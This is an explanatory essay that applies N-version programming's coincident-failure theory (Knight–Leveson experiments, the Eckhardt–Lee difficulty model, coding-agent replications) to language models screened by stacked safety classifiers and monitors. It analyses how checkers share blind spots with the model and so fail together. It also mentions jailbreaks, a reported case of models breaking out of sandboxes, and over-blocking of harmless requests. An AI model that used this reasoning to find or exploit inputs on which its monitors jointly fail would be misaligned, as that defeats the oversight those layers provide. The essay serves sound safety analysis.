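# Coincident-failure models from N-version programming, applied to language models screened by safety classifiers

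## Redundant software and screened language models

N-version programming is a method of making software reliable by having several teams write the same program. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis developed it at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the 1970s. The teams work from the same specification of what the program must do, without contact with one another. The finished programs, called versions, run side by side on the same input, while another program compares their outputs and acts on the majority's answer. If one of three versions contains a mistake, the other two outvote it.

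An identical spare protects a machine against worn parts because two parts seldom break at the same moment, but a copy of a program has the same mistakes as the original and fails on the same inputs. Redundant software therefore needs programs that differ, and Chen and Avižienis sought that difference by having people write the programs without conferring. The approach's fundamental conjecture, as Avižienis later called it, was that independent programming would greatly reduce the chance of the same fault appearing in several versions. He also hoped to save money, since developers might be able to build a reliable system from versions that had not been fully verified.

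Engineers had long followed a similar rule for hardware, called defence in depth. A nuclear plant has concrete containment, shutdown rods and borated water, which protect the public in physically different ways. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) lists railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection among the systems where engineers extended the rule to software.

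Redundant software was attractive partly because it seemed to offer more reliability than testing alone could show. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that aviation authorities' demands on flight-control software usually translate into one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and that the software-based protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Many projects set requirements higher than their budgeted testing can confirm. If two versions each failed once in 1,000 demands and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million demands, a rate that would take millions of tests to demonstrate directly.

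### Voting and all-must-fail arrangements

Majority voting suits a system that must keep producing an answer. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its computers need a correct output at every moment, and a voter can supply one only if correct versions outnumber faulty ones. A reactor, by contrast, can be shut down safely. Its protection system can consist of two channels, either of which can order a shutdown, so harm follows only if both fail to order one when it is needed. Bishop calls this arrangement a fail-safe pair.

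He compares the two arrangements by supposing that each version has a probability *p* of being fault-free, independently of the others. A group of three has a fault-free majority with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). The pair is unsafe only if both members are faulty, which has probability (1 − *p*)². With *p* = 0.9, the trio lacks a fault-free majority in 2.8 per cent of cases and the pair is unsafe in 1 per cent. As *p* approaches 1, the trio's figure approaches three times the pair's, because a trio contains three pairs of versions that could both be faulty.

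In exchange, the pair causes unnecessary shutdowns, because one faulty channel is enough to stop a healthy reactor. In a voting trio, a single faulty version cannot change the outcome.

### A language model and its checkers

Developers who put protective layers around a language model mostly use the all-must-fail pattern, because a language model also has a safe state, which is to decline to answer. Below, the generator is the language model being screened. A checker is any component that judges the generator's input, output or actions, whether it is a small classifier, another language model or a set of rules. The generator and its checkers form a stack.

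OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes one such stack. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, is a language model that can browse the web, run commands in a terminal and read a user's files. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards against people seeking help with biological weapons.

The innermost layer is the generator's own training. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, meaning research that serves both medicine and weapons. The next layer is a fast topical classifier that only decides whether a piece of content concerns biology. If it does, the content goes to a reasoning monitor, a slower language model that works through the content before classifying it. The monitor assigns the generator's response to a category in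 a taxonomy of biological threats, and the category determines whether the user may see the response. This screening covers all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, calls to external tools and final answers. In the last layer, automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats look through conversations for users to ban. A ban may come too late to block any one answer, but it can cut short a long series of attempts.

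OpenAI describes the system-level protections as defence in depth and states that anyone trying to obtain hazardous content would have to get past the model's refusals and every layer of system protection. However, the reasoning monitor reads only what the topical classifier passes to it, so content that the classifier wrongly labels as unrelated to biology never reaches the monitor. A mistake by either the classifier or the monitor is enough to let hazardous content past both, so they count as a single checker behind the generator. This gives OpenAI good reason to set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95 per cent of biology-related content, and to tolerate the many harmless conversations that it escalates.

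Developers have since added more layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, and can interrupt an answer in progress. It also describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with GPT-6 Astra, the company began monitoring all tool-using activity in external deployment for signs that the model itself was misbehaving. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* opens with the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle".

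### The multiplication argument

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives a million requests it should refuse and wrongly answers 1 in 100 of them. A safety classifier, tested on requests of the same kind, wrongly passes 1 in 50. If the two fail independently, the combined failure rate is 1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000. The model answers 10,000 of the million requests, the classifier stops 9,800 of those answers, and 200 get through.

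The calculation assumes that the 10,000 requests on which the model failed are no harder for the checker than the other 990,000, which cannot be inferred from the two rates. If the checker instead misses half of those 10,000, then 5,000 harmful answers get through, or 1 in 200 requests. The checker's overall rate could still be the same. It would pass 20,000 of the million requests, with 5,000 of those mistakes on requests where the model also failed and 15,000 on requests that the model refused. In the worst case, all 10,000 of the model's failures are among the checker's 20,000 mistakes, and the checker stops none of the harmful answers. In the best case, none of them are, and no harmful answers get through. The two separate rates are compatible with any result from zero to 1 in 100.

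Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point with more layers in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten protections that each fail independently with probability 0.1 all fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰, which makes them far safer than one protection that fails with probability 0.01. If the ten always fail together, that probability is 0.1 and the single protection is safer. Dung and Mai focus mainly on methods of training a model to be safe, and less on classifiers around a finished one, but the arithmetic applies to both. They note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth.

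A developer can claim to have several layers of safeguards without claiming that the layers fail independently. OpenAI comes closer to claiming independence in its GPT-5.6 card, where it discusses cyberattacks. It argues that meaningful help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that if every exchange needs its own jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its training should make it refuse), the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially. A universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, would leave the attacker with one obstacle instead of many, so OpenAI puts most of its effort into blocking universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work for one task.

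### What the rates mean

An input is one case that a system must handle, called a "demand" in the older literature. Littlewood and colleagues count the whole course of temperatures, pressures and flow rates during an incident as one demand on a reactor's protection system, because a single reading is not enough to determine whether the program will respond correctly. By the same reasoning, an input to a language model is the conversation so far and any web pages or files the model has fetched.

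Conventional programs fail systematically. If a program fails on an input, it will fail on that input again until somebody repairs the fault. Littlewood and colleagues explain that engineers still speak of probabilities because nobody can predict which input will come next, so the sequence of failures is random even though each failure is fixed in advance. A language model usually adds more randomness because it samples its words, so it may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. The usage distribution *Q* gives the probability of each input in real use. For a program A that fails on a fixed set of inputs, the failure rate P(A) is the sum of *Q*(x) over every input x in that set.

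The joint failure rate of two components, P(AB), is the same sum taken over the inputs on which both fail. Each such occasion is a coincident failure. Failure independence means that

P(AB) = P(A) × P(B).

Bishop measures how far failures depart from independence with a dependency factor, D = P(AB) / (P(A) × P(B)), which equals 1 when they are independent. In the invented example, a checker that misses half of the model's failures gives D = 25.

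All three rates are specific to a particular *Q*, and changing the test set can change them greatly. ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 for avoiding unsafe answers to non-violent illicit requests on OpenAI's standard set, and 0.826 on a harder set modelled on difficult conversations from real use. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also tried to estimate rates in ordinary traffic. It had GPT-5.6 Sol regenerate the final turn of past conversations with its previous model, and forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. Both kinds of figure can be correct, but a rate from one kind of test cannot validly be multiplied by a rate from the other. This mistake is easy to make with the figures in the ChatGPT agent card, because OpenAI tested the topical classifier on content resembling production traffic and the reasoning monitor on examples chosen for their difficulty.

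### Misses and false alarms

A checker makes a miss when it passes something it should have stopped, and a false alarm when it stops something harmless. These two kinds of error accumulate differently as a developer adds layers.

A harmful answer reaches the user only if every layer misses it, so adding a checker can only shrink the set of harmful answers that escape. If the layers fail independently, the joint miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. This is usually the best a developer can hope for, because overlapping weaknesses push the joint rate above the product. A joint rate below the product would require a checker that does especially well where the model does badly. Such checkers are possible in principle, and a later theory of software diversity set out the conditions for them.

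A harmless request, by contrast, goes unanswered if any layer blocks it. Three checkers that each block 1 harmless request in 100 will together block 2.97 per cent if their false alarms are independent, and never more than 3 per cent. If all three block the same requests, the total stays at 1 per cent. Correlation between checkers thus makes a stack less safe but also reduces the number of harmless requests it blocks. These false alarms matter a lot because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 1,000 harmful ones, and the three checkers with independent errors will block nearly 30,000 of the rest.

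Developers do accept false alarms. On OpenAI's set of hard examples, about a third of what the reasoning monitor in ChatGPT agent flagged should have passed, and OpenAI says it accepted the loss of some safe uses in order to catch more dangerous ones. It also says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that they can inconvenience benign users, and lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5.2 block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research and hand the request to another model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with the preceding version and maintains that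 the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, most of the blocks that disappeared were presumably false alarms.

A developer therefore cannot keep adding checkers until the product of their miss rates looks small enough. Every checker blocks some harmless requests, and its benefit depends on how many of the generator's failures it catches. A developer cannot work that out from the checker's overall miss rate. Experiments in the 1980s found that programs written by separate teams did not fail independently, and theorists traced the coincident failures to inputs that were hard for every team. A generator and its checkers are neural networks that do different jobs but often learn from much the same data. Do they share blind spots, meaning sets of inputs on which generator and checker both fail for the same reason? If so, could a developer predict where those blind spots lie from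 the difficulty of each input?

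## The Knight–Leveson experiments and their repetition with coding agents

Engineers were already using redundant software on aircraft and railways before anyone tested Avižienis's conjecture directly. Some early experimenters had counted two versions as correct whenever their outputs agreed, which would hide any mistake the versions shared. Others had found faults common to several versions, but had not designed their experiments to measure dependence. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) described an experiment designed mainly to test independence statistically. John Knight worked at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, and students at both universities wrote the programs.

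### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The task, which came from an aerospace company, was a simplified part of an anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points on a plane, representing radar echoes, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It first checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results according to rules supplied with the input, and signals a launch only if every relevant combination holds. Each program had to output its intermediate results as well as its decision, for a total of 241 true-or-false values per input.

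Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute had exposed. Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine then each wrote a version in Pascal. They could consult any reference work but could not discuss the project with one another. Most had only a few months of computing experience outside their degrees, although a few had several years.

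Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They also gave every student the same function for comparing real numbers to limited precision, because in the earlier experiment correct programs had sometimes seemed to disagree only because they did their arithmetic in a different order.

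Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs, drawn from a distribution that Boeing engineers considered realistic for the application. They compared the outputs with those of another program, the "gold" version, which had already run on several million test cases. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold version's. An undetected mistake in the gold version could have distorted the counts, but six of the 27 versions agreed with it on every input, so all six would have to contain the same mistake.

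Six of the 27 versions never failed. The other 21 failed between 2 and 9,656 times, and even the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of inputs. On average, a version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and at most eight failed on the same input.

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
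| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

### The test of independence

Some coincident failures would occur by chance even if the versions failed independently. To work out how many, Knight and Leveson estimated each version's failure probability *p*ᵢ from its failures in the million tests, and assumed that this probability was the same for every input. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

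P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p₂₇).

For exactly one failure, one version must fail while the other 26 succeed. Replacing (1 − pᵢ) with pᵢ in the product gives the probability that only version *i* fails, and the sum over all versions is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + ⋯ + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The probability of two or more failures is what remains, Pₘ = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over *n* independent inputs, the number *K* of coincident failures has a binomial distribution with mean nPₘ, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a heavily biased coin. For large *n* this is close to a normal distribution, so Knight and Leveson calculated

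z = (K − nPₘ) / √(nPₘ(1 − Pₘ)),

which is the distance of the observed count from the expected one, in standard deviations.

Knight and Leveson's published failure rates make Pₘ about 0.000127, so independence would produce about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives the same figure. The observed count was 1,255, which gives a *z* of 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. The normal approximation is poor when probabilities are close to zero, as the post points out, but the gap is so large that a more exact method would also reject independence.

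The value of *z* depends on the number of tests as well as on the strength of the dependence. The ratio of observed to expected coincidences, about ten, is a better measure of strength, but it averages over very different pairs of versions. Version 7, from Virginia, failed 71 times, and versions 12 and 14, both from Irvine, failed on all 71 of those inputs. Bishop's dependency factor for versions 7 and 12 is therefore about 2,300. Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same input as a version from Virginia.

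Every common fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved versions from both universities, which is evidence against the idea that the students made the same mistakes because they had the same teachers.

Voting still reduced the average failure rate, from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 for a group of three voting by majority, a figure Knight and Leveson gave later. But the group rate was roughly thirty to forty times what it would have been if the versions had failed independently, which works out to about 0.000001 from the published rates.

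Knight and Leveson concluded that failures were not independent for this particular problem, and that assuming independence would overestimate a redundant system's reliability. They did not claim that N-version programming never works, and they thought more versions might still reach a required reliability. However, until there was more evidence, they advised against relying on the method in systems where failure could kill people.

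### The same mistake and the same hard input

Knight and Leveson located 45 faults in the 21 failing versions. The number of faults in a program was a poor guide to how often it failed. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Faults that appeared in only one program tended to be slips. One programmer forgot to assign a result along one path through a function, so the function returned whatever was in memory and the program failed 607 times. In another program, one wrong index, y[i] instead of y[j], caused 1,297 failures.

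The shared faults were mostly subtler misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near 0 and 180 degrees, so two different angles can have cosines that are equal at limited precision. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs, so programs with the same mistake need not fail together.

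Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, with the difference due to the surrounding code. The second program's 37 failures were all on inputs where the first also failed.

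In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that failures coincided in two ways. In some cases programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that certain parts of the task were harder than others. In other cases the errors were different but caused failures on the same inputs. Brilliant and colleagues attributed this to special cases in the input that cause difficulty in several parts of a solution.

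The second finding had puzzled Knight and Leveson, because some of the faults involved were in unrelated parts of the programs. They came to see that the faults were connected by what the programs computed along the paths that a given input took. For example, if three echoes lie almost in a line, one program may fail because it mishandles nearly straight angles, and another because it mishandles the very large circle passing through all three. Comparing the source code of the two versions would not reveal that they could fail on the same input.

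Clearer instructions or better training might prevent an error that many programmers make at one step, but neither would remove an input that is awkward at several steps at once. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes to the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a report to NASA, includes work by Knight and Paul Ammann that mapped the inputs on which the same programs failed. The maps give some idea of what such special cases look like. Knight and Ammann varied two numbers in the input over a fine grid and held the rest fixed. In the published cross-sections, the failures formed solid regions, with no correct answers inside. The regions differed greatly in size. One was visible with grid points 0.2 apart, while another needed points a millionth apart.

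Ammann and Knight hoped to use this geometry by rerunning the same program on slightly shifted radar points, which would often move the input out of the failure region. In their pilot study, larger shifts were more likely to succeed, but the same shift could work well for one fault and poorly for another. A random test usually misses a small failure region. Two versions fail together only on inputs where their failure regions overlap, and the special cases described by Brilliant and colleagues are a plausible reason for such overlaps.

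### Criticism from UCLA

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a careless imitation of N-version programming. In a later experiment at UCLA, six teams wrote flight-control software under stricter rules, and the researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Avižienis and Lyu took this as evidence that proper discipline largely prevents similar errors.

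Knight and Leveson responded to their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results. They pointed out that counting identical faults does not show whether failures coincide, because different faults can cause failures on the same input and the same fault can cause different failures. They found no test of independence and no failure rates in the published UCLA results. Meanwhile, a NASA group that included Kelly had run 20 versions, developed at four universities by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs and had also rejected independence.

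The critics also thought that Knight and Leveson had tested the programs too little. Joseph called 200 acceptance cases unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 cases were meant only to confirm that each version was fit for the experiment. The programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, although the inputs in at least one of those experiments may have been unusually difficult. Knight and Leveson also cited a study of eight versions in which Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures, and suggested that people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

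Joseph also objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if several versions produce similar wrong outputs, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any case in which a majority failed. They replied that a system that cannot produce a correct output when it needs one has also failed. Their definition suits a voting system that must keep producing answers, but it would not suit a fail-safe pair. The launch programs gave true-or-false outputs, so two versions that were wrong about the same value necessarily agreed, and recounting the votes value by value gave identical results.

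Critics also argued that the launch task left less room for different solutions than UCLA's, because its specification was 6 pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that their specification was short because it contained only requirements. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which gave its teams less freedom, and Avižienis and his colleagues had acknowledged that parts of it were overspecified. As for the use of students, all of these experiments had used them. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as that of a Virginia student with no such experience.

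Knight and Leveson's reply shows that UCLA's results did not contradict the 1986 experiment, but it does not establish that a stricter process would have left the dependence between failures unchanged. They accepted that only a controlled comparison of development methods on the same problem could settle that question, and no such comparison existed.

### Coding agents write the launch program

The cost of human programmers limited these experiments to a few dozen versions. The preprint *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with language models in place of students. A coding agent is a language model inside software, called a harness, that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own work. Ron and colleagues combined five harnesses with a total of 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They gave each combination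 the original specification and fifteen sample inputs with outputs, and asked it to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal.

Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screen of 200 random cases. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a Python program they had checked with 82 tests. They kept the 1986 definition of failure and formula for *z*.

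| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per version, in a million inputs | 702 | 387.44 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | about 127 | 115.36 |
| *z* | 100.51 | 29.20 |

Ron and colleagues state that 24 of the 1986 versions failed at least once, but the original table shows 21. The agents' programs failed less often on average than the students' did, but the two sets of rates come from different usage distributions. Ron and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the possible range rather than following the profile from Boeing. The specification has also been in print since 1986. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible confounder but do not test whether any model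 had seen the problem before.

The agents' ratio of observed to expected coincidences, 3.7, does not show that they came closer to independence than the students. *K* counts an input once, whether two versions fail on it or eighteen, while the expected count grows with every pair of versions added. Within each language, the expected counts were much smaller, at 2.70 for Pascal, 4.91 for Rust and 23.97 for Python, but the observed count was 419 in all three. (A recalculation by Shape of Code gave slightly different observed counts, between 424 and 426.) The repeated number suggests that programs in every language failed on the same block of inputs.

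Voting results also support the view that a single set of inputs, on which more than a third of the programs failed together, can explain almost all the dependence in the experiment. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted the inputs on which at least two members failed. No group failed more than 419 times, and 11,844 groups never failed. If eighteen programs all failed on the same 419 inputs and no other failures coincided, 5,406 groups would contain at least two of the eighteen, and the average over all groups would be 130.96 failures, compared with the published average of 130.99.

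This pattern persisted across languages and agents. For each pair of programs that had both failed at least once, Ron and colleagues calculated the correlation φ, which is 1 when two programs fail on exactly the same inputs. It was exactly 1 for 81 of 146 pairs in different languages and 87 of 158 pairs from different agents, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent. None of the eleven admitted Codex programs failed, but every other agent produced programs that did.

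Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to two of the fifteen launch conditions. Both require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. If one angle of the triangle is wider than 90 degrees, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter also contains the points, so these programs sometimes report that the points do not fit when they do. Rust programs failed only on these two conditions, so in Rust, at least, the 419 shared failures must have come from them.

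Two other conditions were ambiguous. The specification did not make clear whether programs should measure an angle directly, up to 180 degrees, or also allow its complement, up to 360. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it changes the answer in very close cases because the comparison function tolerates small differences. Ron and colleagues write in their introduction that most errors stem from weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports this for the angle conditions but much less for the circle conditions, which are better described as hard than ambiguous, since the specification was clear and many agents still solved a different problem.

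Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. Much of the improvement came from one very bad program, which had 10,469 failures, more than half of the experiment's total. Two sound partners would always outvote it. Voting could not correct the shared block of failures when a group included two of the eighteen programs that had it. Ron and colleagues consider the improvement strong evidence that redundancy is useful with coding agents. A developer might do better to use one of the 27 programs that never failed, if it could be recognised.

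The experiment covers one specification, and each configuration wrote only one program per language, so another run would probably give different counts.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, also a preprint, used many small problems instead of one larger one. They started from 1,651 programming-contest problems and removed those that earlier models had almost always solved or almost always failed, and those with short solutions. Twelve models wrote programs for the remaining 224 problems in five languages and under three kinds of prompt, with five samples for every combination. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and did not include the largest systems of the time.

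Programs had to pass three basic tests, which eliminated 40.8 per cent of them. The rest faced ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of about twenty edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of *T* tests, and their failures fall at random among the tests, they will share an average of

E = FᵢFⱼ / T

failures. Nogueira and colleagues divided the difference between the observed and expected number by its standard deviation. The average result was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, where independence would give zero. About 66 per cent of pairs on ordinary tests, and 72 per cent on edge cases, failed together significantly more often than chance allowed.

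They conclude that failures become more aligned on difficult inputs, but their score exaggerates the increase. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests out of T score √(T − 1), which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for twenty, so the same overlap produces a higher score on the larger set of edge cases.

To measure how much this dependence reduces the benefit of majority voting, Nogueira and colleagues simulated votes. They counted a program or voting group as correct only if it passed every test for a problem. For each group, they calculated how often a majority would pass every test if the group's members failed independently, each at its own observed rate. The gain expected under independence is that figure minus the members' average reliability. They defined redundancy effectiveness as the share of this gain that voting achieved.

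For example, suppose three programs each fail 2 of 30 tests. If their failures were independent, a majority vote would pass all 30 tests about 68 per cent of the time. If all three fail the same two tests, a majority vote does no better than a single program.

Over all the problems, groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of the available gain and groups of five achieved 0.44. Absolute reliability rose only from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 and 0.91. Groups drawn from a single model did worse, at 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five, while groups that mixed models reached 0.44. Mixing languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five, so the choice of models affected the result more than the number of versions.

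Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which stemmed from the same mistake. The programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. On another problem, many programs used a slow method where a fast one existed, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

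In their 1990 analysis, Brilliant and colleagues found that programs could fail the same tests because of different mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs could also make the same mistake but fail different tests. Test results alone therefore cannot be used to tell whether two programs share a mistake. Even if they fail few of the same tests in one set, they may share a misunderstanding that causes them to fail together on another.

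### Why the null models treat every input as equally hard

Knight and Leveson assumed that a given program had the same probability of failing on each test case. They considered this reasonable because they knew of no faults before testing and generated the cases at random. The assumption is harmless for a single program, because a randomly drawn input will cause failure with probability *p*ᵢ wherever the program's faults are.

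Differences in difficulty between inputs matter when the failure probabilities of two programs are multiplied. If every input were equally hard for programmers, one version's failure on an input would reveal nothing about that input, and separate development would be enough to make failures independent. If some inputs are harder than others, a failure is evidence that the input is hard, so a second version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two programmers have never met and have nothing in common.

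Suppose that 1,000 of every million inputs are hard, and that each version has a 50% chance of failing on each hard input and never fails on the others. Each version will fail on about 500 inputs per million. The null model multiplies the two versions' failure rates and predicts that a pair will fail together on an average of 0.25 inputs per million. The actual average would be 250, a thousand times as many, even though only the difficulty of the inputs connects the two versions' failures.

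Rejecting the null model therefore shows that programs do not fail independently across the inputs they receive, but not why. That is reason enough for a builder of redundant systems not to multiply their failure probabilities. Hard inputs alone could produce the excess of coincident failures. So could a shared cause, such as a textbook or a body of training data that leads programmers or models to make the same mistakes on inputs no harder than the rest. Ron and colleagues reused the 1986 formulas, so their *z* of 29.20 is also consistent with either explanation.

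Nogueira and colleagues made the same assumption. They calculated expected overlap as if each program's failures were drawn at random from the *T* tests, with every test equally likely, and they also used the same probability for every test when measuring the gain available from voting. They acknowledge the problem and separated ordinary tests from edge cases partly to reduce it. But tests within each group can still vary in difficulty, so the values 0.43 and 0.44 measure how far the programs fall short of independence but do not separate the effect of hard tests from that of habits the models share.

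Separating the two would require estimating how often programs fail on each input, instead of a single failure rate for each program. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already published a model that does this in 1985, and Knight and Leveson cited it in their reply. The model assigns each input its own probability of failure through what is now called a difficulty function.

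## The Eckhardt–Lee model of input difficulty

NASA's Langley Research Center published Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* in January 1985, when engineers were considering redundant software for flight control. An earlier proposal had used a single correlation coefficient to account for dependence between versions. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) doubted that one number could be enough, because the chance that versions fail together probably varies from input to input. They instead used a function with a value for every input, the difficulty function θ(x), which they called the intensity of coincident errors.

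### Two random draws

The model contains two random draws. The system receives an input x drawn from the usage distribution Q, independently of earlier inputs, and a development project produces a program π drawn with probability P(π) from a population of possible programs. Eckhardt and Lee imagine this population as the programs that different programmers could write from the specification, or as the results of repeating one project many times. Nobody could list all the programs or their probabilities, but the argument only requires that they exist.

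The score v(π, x) is 1 if program π fails on input x and 0 if it succeeds. Averaging one program's scores over all inputs, weighted by Q, gives that program's failure rate. Eckhardt and Lee also held the input fixed and averaged over programs:

θ(x) = Σ P(π) v(π, x), summed over all programs π.

θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on input x. A conventional program fails on x either always or never, so θ(x) = 0.3 means that 30 per cent of projects would produce a program that always fails on x. "Difficulty" is a loose name for θ, since it includes failures from any cause, including an ambiguous sentence in the specification.

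The average of θ over inputs, E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x), is the expected failure rate of a randomly chosen version.

### The joint failure rate

Suppose two versions are independent draws from the same population. On a fixed input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ²].

The variance of θ is the average of its square minus the square of its average, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore

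P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Assuming independence gives a joint failure rate of (E[θ])², the product of the two mean failure rates. This estimate omits the variance of θ, which cannot be negative, so it never overestimates the joint failure rate of an average pair and underestimates it whenever difficulty varies.

Dividing by E[θ], the probability that the first version fails, gives the probability that the second fails on an input that has defeated the first:

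P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

For n versions, the same steps give P(all n fail) = E[θⁿ]. Given that n versions have failed, the next one fails with probability E[θⁿ⁺¹]/E[θⁿ]. This ratio never falls as n grows, because each failure is more evidence that the input is hard. It approaches the highest value of θ among the inputs that occur in use.

The variance is zero only if θ has the same value on every input that can occur, so only then are the failures of two versions independent on average. Eckhardt and Lee proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for any number of versions. The size of θ does not affect independence. Versions that failed with probability 0.4 on every input would be nearly useless but would fail independently, while versions that failed very rarely, but always on the same few inputs, would have strongly dependent failures.

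Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half of the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly above the 0.25 expected from independent coins. Neither coin affects the other, but they agree more often because they share the condition, just as two versions share the input.

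### Three classes of input

In the following invented example, 90 per cent of inputs are easy, 9 per cent are moderate and 1 per cent are hard.

| Class | Frequency Q | θ | Part of the mean failure rate, Qθ | Part of the joint failure rate, Qθ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |
| Moderate | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 | 0.000036 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
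| All inputs | 1 | | 0.0077 | 0.0025369 |

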